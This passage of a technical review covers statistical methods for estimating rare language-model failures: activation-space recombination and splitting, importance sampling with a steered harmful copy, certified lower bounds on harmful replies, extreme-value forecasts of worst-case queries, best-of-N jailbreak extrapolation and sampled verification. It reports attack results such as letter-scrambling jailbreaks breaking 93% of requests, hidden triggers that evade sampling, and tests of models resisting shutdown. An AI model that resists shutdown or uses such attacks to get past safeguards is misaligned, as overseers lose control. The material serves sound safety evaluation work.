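These methods fail if they cannot find any input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. One can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from the model's internal values, without finding such an input.

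Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) is their main attempt. Just before its output, each of these models has 512 numbers, called activations, which a final matrix turns into a score (a logit) for every token. The method has four steps.

1. Record the activations for n random inputs.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Split each activation vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. The direction is that of the shortest rescaled vector that makes the model output the target.
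4. Combine every a with every b, and count the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

Recombining the two parts of 65,536 sampled inputs gives 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting makes it possible to count the failures among them without checking each one. The gain depends on how much each part contributes to the failure. Suppose a and b are independent standard normal numbers and the model fails when a + b exceeds 5√2, which has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling needs about 3.5 million inputs to produce one failure on average, but a few thousand are enough if they are recombined. If the model instead fails whenever a alone exceeds 5, recombining does not help, because every combination reuses an a that was already in the sample.

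Recombining also assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples than its normal budget, and its accuracy still levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They conclude that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

They scored each estimate p̂ against the reference value p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

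$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives averages over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single number to report for every target. Plain sampling can do roughly as well as this constant at this budget. The normal fit method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates from it.

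| Model | Constant | Normal fit | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, followed by QLD and then the normal fit. The random walk improved relative to ITGIS as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models. The ranking varied between distributions. On Spanish text with the four-layer model, ITGIS had a loss of 1.66 and the random walk 2.19.

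Even the best results are rough. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to every estimate being about four times too low or eleven times too high. These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many of the estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, ap̂ᶜ + b, which turns every zero into b. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities of other rare targets, which an evaluator would not normally have.

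The experiment is also far from a real chatbot, where the tokens in a message are not independent and the failures that matter usually take many tokens to write. Wu and Hilton suggest that a separate model could generate realistic inputs and a second language model could judge longer outputs. They also point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the method's probability of producing each prompt. Nobody can compute this probability for human testers or for most automated searches that adapt to the last reply.

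### Splitting inside the model

Small random changes are easier to make to an image than to text, where changing one token can change the whole meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu avoid this problem by running adaptive multilevel splitting on the activations instead of the text. They used the same models, distributions and range of probabilities (10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵) as Wu and Hilton.

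The method records 65,536 activation vectors, rescales them as QLD does, and fits each coordinate with a simple probability distribution that has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so it reaches zero when the model would output the target. Splitting starts from 2,000 of the recorded vectors and makes 900 small moves per vector at each level. The moves follow the gradient of the fitted distribution, which pulls the vectors back toward typical activations, while the rising score levels push them toward the target. The method requires access to internal values, but the search needs only the last part of the model.

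The result is a failure probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested how much this matters on 12 targets for hexadecimal strings, the hardest distribution. One of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low with their usual tails, compared with 11 when they used the tails of a normal distribution. Like QLD, splitting can also reach activations that no text would produce, and then it counts failures that cannot happen.

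#### Why the ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates with a family of losses in which the evaluator chooses how heavily to penalise underestimation. Leaving out a small correction that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, the loss is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat{p}} (t-p)\,t^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The factor t^(−α) gives more weight to errors near zero, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. At α = 2 this is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 the loss is 2(√m + 1/√m − 2) whether the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of m. The next table compares the average losses of the two activation methods, where lower is better.

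| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With the symmetric penalty, splitting wins clearly on two models and about ties on the third. With the harsher penalty for underestimation, QLD wins on all three, even though the estimates are the same.

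The reason is that the two methods make different mistakes. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting is closer to the truth on the whole, but its errors vary more from target to target, and some estimates are far too low. At α = 1.5, the loss for an error of a factor of 1,000 is 59 in either direction. At α = 2, it is 5.9 if the estimate is too high and 992 if it is too low. One such underestimate among a hundred perfect estimates would raise the average loss by almost 10, whereas the average would be only 5.9 if every estimate were a thousand times too high.

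The appropriate penalty depends on how the estimate will be used. An airline deciding how many human agents to assign to refund complaints loses about as much from an overestimate as from an underestimate. Someone screening a model for a catastrophic failure would rather investigate false alarms than miss a real failure, which favours QLD. Another option is to multiply every splitting estimate by ten as a safety margin. At α = 2, that would cut the penalty for a thousandfold underestimate from 992 to 94, but would raise the penalty for a perfect estimate from zero to 1.4.

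The importance samplers did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but mostly came last in this one. Under the symmetric penalty, their average losses ranged from 225 to 707. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates without the fitted adjustment, so an estimate of zero stayed zero and received a large penalty. They also fixed a bug in the published code for QLD, which improved its results. The two sets of losses are therefore not directly comparable. A practitioner without known probabilities to calibrate against can't make the adjustment either, so a search that finds nothing gives an estimate of zero, as it did in Parulekar and Liu's test.

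Splitting's lead over QLD under the symmetric penalty is less certain than the averages suggest. The reference values come from 4.3 billion runs, so a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appeared about four times, and its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the noisiest references, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model. Its advantage remained when they gave more weight to the rarest of the remaining targets. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

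### Rare replies to a single prompt

All these experiments had random inputs and a fixed output for each input. An evaluator may instead want the elicitation probability of one important prompt. Importance sampling works here too, but it samples replies instead of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a steered copy of the model as the proposal. Steering adds a fixed vector to the copy's activations to make harmful replies more likely. The estimate then weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

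That ratio is a product over all the tokens in the reply, so the problem of many dimensions returns for long replies. If each token's ratio had a mean square of 1.05 and the ratios were independent, the weight of a 128-token reply would have a mean square of about 515. One remedy in the paper is to generate only the first part of the reply with the unsafe copy and the rest with the original model, so that the later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1. Switching after 20 tokens reduces the mean square in this example to 2.7. Computing the weights requires the output probabilities of both models, and steering requires access to internal values.

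The estimate can still be far too low if the original model can give kinds of harmful replies that the copy rarely gives. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound that remains valid even if the samples miss harmful replies.

#### Adding up harmful branches

For a given prompt, the model gives the exact probability of each token in a reply after the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability that a reply begins with a particular sequence. Suppose an evaluator finds a three-token opening that already states a false refund rule, and its tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Replies that start this way have a total probability of 0.001. A second opening that states the false rule has a probability of 0.0002. Because it is not a continuation of the first, the two probabilities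 can be added, so the elicitation probability is at least 0.0012.

In general, if H is a set of harmful openings and none of them continues another, then

$$p_{\text{elicit}}(x) \ge \sum_{y \in H} \Pr(y \mid x).$$

The bound is certain for the scored behaviour, so it needs no confidence level. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the bound never falls as the search continues. It requires that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful whatever follows. A scorer that passes a reply with a false refund rule if the chatbot corrects it in the next sentence would break this condition.

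Exploring the whole tree is impossible, so Nazeri and colleagues guide the search. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies from an unrestricted model and compute the difference between their average activations. The search favours openings that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is poor, the search finds less and the bound is weaker but still valid. Computing the bound requires only output probabilities, so an evaluator without access to the activations could use a cruder search.

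#### What the bounds came to

They ran seven experiments on three open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for help with dangerous or illegal acts. Each experiment had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and used five temperatures, with the model limited to its 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. The bounds apply only to a model run with the same settings. They ranged from zero to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and many were below 10⁻¹⁰. In five of the experiments, plain sampling with the same budget never produced a harmful reply, so it gave a lower bound of zero. In one case, the search found an odd token that was always among the ten most likely despite its low probability. After that token, the model went on to give harmful replies.

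When harmful replies were common, the certain bound was little use. In one experiment, plain sampling found harmful replies 10% of the time, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 23.5%. The certain bound for the same prompt and settings was 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 1,000 tokens, the search had covered only a tiny part of the harmful branches.

The bounds are also unsuitable for comparing settings. For one prompt, the bound was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at a temperature of 0.4 and 5 × 10⁻⁸ at 0.6. The model may be safer at 0.6, or the search may only have worked less well there. In six of the seven experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of those terms would have counted too. The proof does not account for such scoring errors.

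#### Why there is no useful upper bound

An evaluator could calculate a matching upper bound by subtracting the total probability of all replies known to be harmless from 1. But a reply that starts harmlessly can still turn harmful, so the evaluator has to follow it to its end before counting it as harmless. If each of 128 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the complete reply would have a probability of 0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and checking it would lower the upper bound from 1 to 0.9999986. A useful upper bound would require checking replies that together make up nearly all of the probability.

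For upper limits, Nazeri and colleagues therefore use plain sampling and Clopper-Pearson intervals. Their budget of 1,000 tokens allowed about 11 to 95 replies per setting, which gave 95% upper limits between 3.8% and 28.4%. For a prompt with a guaranteed lower bound of 10⁻⁷, the true elicitation probability could be anywhere from 10⁻⁷ to several percent.

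## Forecasting failures at a larger scale than the test

An airline that tests its chatbot on 900 customer queries may receive 90,000 after release. The riskiest of those will probably be riskier than anything in the test, because a random sample of 900 has only a 1% chance of containing a query from the riskiest 1 in 90,000. If the chatbot answers each test query once without a mistake, its failure rate could be as high as 0.33% by the rule of three, which would mean 300 failures after release. Importance sampling could find such failures if the airline knew which queries to oversample. Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures from an ordinary test by measuring how close each query came to causing one.

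The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a reply to it shows the failure being tested for. Suppose one query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false refund rule and another has a 1 in a billion chance. Both will almost certainly pass if each is tested with one reply, but the first is far more worrying. A test that every query passes can therefore still contain information about how quickly the risk grows toward the queries most likely to fail.

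If the failure is one particular sentence, the evaluator can compute its elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities in a single run. But a false refund rule can be worded in many ways, so the evaluator has to sample many replies to each query to measure the chance that the model states the rule in any wording.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Let Q_p(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has an elicitation probability at or above it. Jones and colleagues use Q_p(n) as their forecast for the worst of n queries, but it is a typical value, not an upper limit. Even if an evaluator knew Q_p(n) exactly, the worst of n random queries would reach or exceed it about 63% of the time, since the chance that none does is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37%.

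The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A higher probability always gives a higher score. A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 10⁻³ has −1.93, 0.5 has 0.37 and 0.9 has 2.25. Scores can take any value, so a line extended through them never predicts a probability above 1.

The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution after rescaling. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding a high value x is

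$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}.$$

The logarithm of this probability is linear in x. The theory does not establish that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power of the computation used, and then test the claim empirically.

Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. The forecast takes four steps.

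1. Compute the scores of all m test queries and keep the ten highest.
2. Estimate S at the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1). Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer this detail from a plot, because Jones and colleagues do not state it.
3. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n.

At that point the score Q satisfies −ln n = aQ + b, so

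$$Q = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q}}.$$

The first formula should have +b, as Schwarzer and Niekum write it. Jones and colleagues print −b, which does not follow from their preceding line.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the airline's chatbot has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ for one false sentence on the riskiest of the 900 test queries and 10⁻⁶ on the tenth riskiest, with the other eight on the line between them. The scores of the two are −2.220 and −2.626, and the estimated shares are 1/901 and 10/901. The line through them has

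$$a = \frac{\ln(1/901) - \ln(10/901)}{-2.220 + 2.626} \approx -5.68, \qquad b \approx -19.41.$$

For 90,000 queries, ln n is 11.41, so Q = −(11.41 − 19.41)/(−5.68) ≈ −1.41. Converting back gives an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. The misprinted formula would have given 99.6%.

A quick check is possible because, on the fitted line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Here the factor is 2/3, so with p written as a power of ten, the exponent goes from −6 to −4 to −2.67 to −1.78, and 10^(−1.78) is 1.7%.

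The forecast depends heavily on the few highest scores. If the riskiest test query had an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴ and nothing else changed, refitting the line would raise the forecast from 1.7% to about 14%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each substance, then computed the probability that each of four models (two versions of Claude and their base models) would answer with a specific harmful sentence. They split the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

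For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. This method extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
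|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, yet they also found that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Both can be true if the other 28% were very bad. Even if every forecast in the better group missed by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to miss by a factor of more than 2,000 on (geometric) average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, but the log-normal fit hardly improved with larger tests.

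The line underestimated 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased. But by the calculation above, even perfect knowledge of Q_p(n) would produce underestimates 63% of the time, so the line's bias toward overestimation is stronger than a comparison with 50% suggests. For a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating.

Jones and colleagues say in their paper's introduction, and again in a summary for general readers, that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. This more favourable figure covers only misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, whereas the 72% covers all combinations of test and deployment size. A test of 900 queries is near the top of the range they studied, where the method works best.

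Another, smaller experiment counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword anywhere, which required 100 to 500 replies per query. In 75% of the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted that a deployment query would exceed 0.5. That figure does not measure how often the method raises false alarms.

In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown, under many system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged the probabilities over sets of ten questions or summarised them in similar ways.

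In the worst-query forecasts, the deployment was at most 900 times as large as the test. For forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but they did not test this. They also assumed throughout that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

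*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* contains a related forecast, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds a risk threshold τ:

$$1 - \Pr\left(p_{\text{elicit}}(x) \le \tau\right)^n.$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports reliable results on 7,725 queries, but 30% of them served as the test set, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. If the evaluator takes the probability in this formula directly from the test queries, the forecast is zero for any threshold above the highest test value, so the evaluator still needs the fitted line.

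### More attempts at the same queries

A different forecast keeps the queries fixed and increases the number of attempts at each one, as when an attacker retries until the model complies. If one attempt at a query succeeds with probability θ, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. For any single query, the chance that every attempt fails therefore shrinks exponentially with N. The average of this chance over many queries can shrink much more slowly, because queries with a tiny θ are likely to keep failing for many attempts. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), these hard queries make the average follow a power law, and one model that lacked them showed no power law.

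Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of θ across queries with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over it gives, for large N,

$$\text{share of queries not yet broken} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

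where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. They estimate α from n attempts per query and extrapolate from the share R(n) already broken:

$$R(N) \approx 1 - \left(1 - R(n)\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 100 attempts break 70% of the queries and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × √0.1 ≈ 91%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two automatic scorers, making 10,000 attempts per request to obtain reference values. Their forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. But the baseline is weak because it treats each request's observed success rate as exact. It forecasts zero for a request with no successes in 100 attempts and nearly 100% by 1,000 attempts for one with a single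 success, so it predicts that the attacker will break almost no further requests after the first 100 attempts.

The 1.66 points cannot be compared with the accuracy of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because Feng and colleagues extrapolate an average success rate over known requests to ten times as many attempts and do not predict the riskiest request yet to arrive. Their forecasts also do not cover attackers who adapt each attempt to the last reply.

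Their results show why testing one attempt per query can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly scrambles letters succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack model.

The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve settings. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates, the largest about six points. The formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest a version in which some requests can never succeed, but a hundred failures are not enough to distinguish an impossible request from one with a success rate of 1 in 10,000.

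Other work gives the approach mixed support. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that fitting a beta distribution to the counts of successes works better than fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic axes, which sometimes predicted rates above 100%. But in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a beta fit with an added share of impossible requests gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts, the point it had been fitted to, while the measured rate was 67%. A single beta distribution could not describe both the requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and the many that succeeded only rarely.

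Kazdan and colleagues also explain how a curve that fits well at small scale can fail to predict results at a larger scale. Suppose the share of unsolved problems after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. At ten attempts the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.008, so a curve fitted there mostly reflects the first term. At 10,000 attempts the first term is only 0.00009, while the second is still 0.004.

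### When the extreme queries are of a different kind

The same problem is more serious for forecasts of the worst query. Suppose one customer query in 20,000 mentions an old voucher scheme, and the chatbot has a 90% chance of giving the false refund sentence on each of these queries. A test of 900 queries has a 96% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come from other queries, and the forecast stays at 1.7%. Among 90,000 queries, the chance of at least one voucher query is 99%, so the worst case is almost certainly about 90%.

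Extreme value theory doesn't prevent this error, because it describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and a large enough sample would include the voucher queries. The sample of 900 contains only ordinary queries, and their tail can be perfectly straight. Deliberately hidden triggers are an extreme version of the same problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can be far too low on real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and computed the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set (2,050 prompts) was only about eight times as large as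 the test set (250 prompts).

These failures are more striking because the method usually overestimates. It treats the highest of 900 scores as a 1-in-901 event, but on a logarithmic scale that score's average rarity is about 1 in 1,600. The fitted line is therefore too steep, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points this raises the forecast on average at every deployment size. This bias probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw so few underestimates.

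A curved tail can also cause large errors in either direction, and ten points are too few to detect the curve. Statisticians describe a tail's shape with a tail index, which is zero for a straight line, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. In the airline example, if the tenth-highest score and the slope at that point stay fixed, a tail index of 0.3 would change the forecast from 1.7% to 79%, and −0.3 would change it to 0.03%. Yet the expected highest test score would differ between these cases by no more than the highest score varies by chance.

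*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that such estimates can easily mislead. In a fit to the 100 most toxic replies to 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The small sample had passed the usual test of fit, so passing that test gives little assurance that an extrapolation is sound. On a logarithmic scale suited to the scores, the tails looked roughly like the Gumbel type. This gives some support for the straight line, but Zhou measured the toxicity of replies, not elicitation probabilities.

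Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, a better forecaster cannot solve the problem, so they propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast one from the other, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Updates may only lower an input's risk score, so that the model does not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training can directly correct only the kinds of rare input in its own large set, so someone still has to collect enough inputs to include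 them.

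## What samples say about inputs that were never tested

An evaluator may want to know whether any input makes the model fail, including untested ones. No finite number of tests can settle this without an assumption about the model.

A function on the numbers from 0 to 1 can equal 0 everywhere except at one point, where it equals 1. A million inputs drawn uniformly at random will all give 0, with probability 1. Picking the inputs by hand doesn't help, because for any finite list there is such a function whose exceptional point is not on it. Choosing each input based on the earlier outputs doesn't help either, because those outputs are all 0.

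A network of ReLU units is continuous, so its output cannot jump at a single point. But three units are enough to build a very narrow spike:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,x-a+w) - 2\max(0,\,x-a) + \max(0,\,x-a-w)}{w}.$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within a distance w of a. If w is 10⁻⁹, a million random inputs have a 0.2% chance of hitting the spike. Text has the same problem even though the number of inputs is finite. If the airline's chatbot gave a false refund rule for exactly one of the 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, a billion random tests would have a 10⁻⁸⁵ chance of finding it.

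The function with one exceptional point separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What can establish it | Is it true of this function? |
|---|---|---|
| No tested input failed | The test record | Yes, unless a test hits a |
| At most a fraction ε of inputs fail | A random sample, with a stated confidence | Yes, for every ε |
| No input fails | A proof, or a test of every input | No |

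*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) gives a version of the second claim for outputs. A set of outputs is an ε-cover if it contains the output for a random input with probability at least 1 − ε. For the function above, the set containing only 0 is an ε-cover however small ε is, even though the function also takes the value 1.

### Assuming that the output changes slowly

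The usual way to rule out narrow spikes is to assume that the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output cannot change faster than some constant rate L:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

If a model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, a spike of height 1 must extend at least 1/L on either side of its peak. For the linear predictor 3x₁ − 4x₂, L is 7 if distance means the largest change in any one input. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we test all 100 combinations of the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every possible input is within 0.05 of a tested one, so these 100 runs guarantee that no output exceeds the largest tested output by more than 7 × 0.05 = 0.35.

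The same grid needs 10¹⁰ runs for ten inputs, or about 317 years at one run per second. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so its grid has about 10^150,000 points. Placing the tests differently can't avoid this growth. A cube with sides of 0.1 around each test has a volume of 10⁻ᵈ in d dimensions. Fewer than 10ᵈ of these cubes cannot fill the space, so some input is more than 0.05 from every test, and the output could be higher there by 0.05L without anyone noticing.

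The number of random tests needed also grows quickly with dimension. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli derive how many uniform draws bring the smallest sampled value within a given error of the true minimum. For an error of 0.1L at 95% confidence, with distance now measured in a straight line, their formula gives 95 draws in two dimensions and 12 billion in ten. The formula can give too few draws because it counts the whole ball around the minimum, including any part outside the region. If the minimum lies in a corner of the region, as it does for a linear function with no zero weights, only one part in 2ᵈ of the ball is inside, so ten dimensions take 1,024 times as many draws.

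The assumption also requires a value for L, but an evaluator with black-box access can only measure slopes between pairs of tested inputs. The largest measured slope can be far below the true L. For the function with one exceptional point, every measured slope is zero unless that point was tested. Some methods use extreme value theory to estimate L from the measured slopes, but a spike that contains no tested input does not affect that estimate either.

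An evaluator with white-box access can prove an upper limit on L, for example by multiplying the limits for each layer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that such limits tend to be very loose for expressive networks. If the limits for ten layers were each double the true value, their product would be 1,024 times too large. They add that computing the exact rate near one input is intractable for general networks.

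### Tolerance limits

Without any assumption about the function, a sample can still limit how often new outputs will be more extreme than the tested ones. Suppose the airline asks its chatbot 3,000 random questions, and the largest refund that it promises is $900. Let q be the amount that exactly 0.1% of replies exceed. The sample's maximum can fall below q only if all 3,000 replies do, which has probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. The airline can therefore be 95% confident that at most one reply in a thousand promises more than $900. In general, for n independent draws,

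$$\Pr(\text{at least a share } R \text{ of outputs lies at or below the sample maximum}) \ge 1 - R^n.$$

Statisticians call such a maximum a tolerance limit, and the result goes back to a 1942 paper by Samuel Wilks. The result is the rule of three with a threshold taken from the sample. It holds for any distribution and any model, but it does not limit the size of the exceptions, so the remaining one reply in a thousand could promise $90,000.

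If we want the interval from the sample's minimum to its maximum to contain a share R of the outputs, the confidence is lower, because values can escape at both ends:

$$1 - nR^{n-1} + (n-1)R^n.$$

For 3,000 draws and R = 99.9%, this is 80%. Raising it to 95% takes about 4,740 draws.

### Finding regions that are almost entirely safe

Marzari and colleagues map where a network is safe, meaning where its output is not negative. They use tolerance limits instead of the exact method, which needs a formal verifier at every step. Their method starts with the whole region as a single box and has four steps.

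1. Draw n random inputs from the box and record the smallest and largest output.
2. If the smallest output is not negative, list the box as safe.
3. If the largest output is negative, list the box as unsafe.
4. Otherwise cut the box in half and test both halves in the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

With confidence α, at most a share 1 − R of each box listed as safe is actually unsafe. This has to hold for all m listed boxes at once, so the number of samples per box must be at least

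$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - \alpha^{1/m})}{\ln R}.$$

For α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, the formula gives about 1,400 samples for one box and about 3,200 for 10,000 boxes. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

On a small network with two inputs, the method listed 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the region in 0.4 seconds. An exact count took 234 minutes and showed that 79.1% of the region was safe. On one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 2,462 boxes covered 97.5% of the region, while the estimate from a million plain samples was that 99.3% was safe. Plain samples give a better estimate of the total but do not show where the safe inputs are. On two other problems, the method listed the entire region as safe, and a formal verifier confirmed that it contained no violations.

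The verifier's result is still stronger than the sampled one. Up to 0.5% of a box that sampling lists as safe may consist of violations, and an attacker could aim for them. The 0.5% is also measured by volume, so if an aircraft encounters those inputs more often than their volume would predict, its probability of failure in the box can be much higher than 0.5%.

### Using sampled ranges inside a verifier

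PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, combines sampling with the linear bounds that formal verifiers use. Those bounds depend on the range of values entering each ReLU, and the ranges a verifier can prove tend to be too wide, especially in deeper layers. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the smallest and largest values observed at each ReLU as the range.

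In a worked example with four ReLU units, the true output ranges from −33 to 18.9. A standard verifier proves that the output lies between −42 and 24.3, while PT-LiRPA, which uses sampled ranges, gives limits of −34.4 and 24.2. Because the sampled ranges may not cover every input, PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee is only that, with a stated confidence, its limits hold for at least a share R of the input region.

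Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli overstate the confidence because they apply the formula for one end, 1 − Rⁿ, to ranges with two ends. Their worked example also uses too few samples. They say 10,000 are enough for R = 99.9% and 99% confidence, but their formula requires about 24,000 for each of the four units.

They also offer a stronger version meant to cover every input in the region. It widens each sampled range by a margin calculated from the gap between the two most extreme values and an estimate of how quickly the tail thins out. Like other uses of extreme value theory, this can fail if the sample missed a narrow spike, because the margin will then be too small.

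Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli report that PT-LiRPA certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did. Part of that gain comes from giving up certainty, so the two kinds of certificate are not interchangeable. The researchers present the method as a complement to formal verification, for problems that verifiers fail to resolve.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a different approach. It replaces the model with another one that cannot change quickly, so nobody has to assume or estimate L. The new model g adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

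$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

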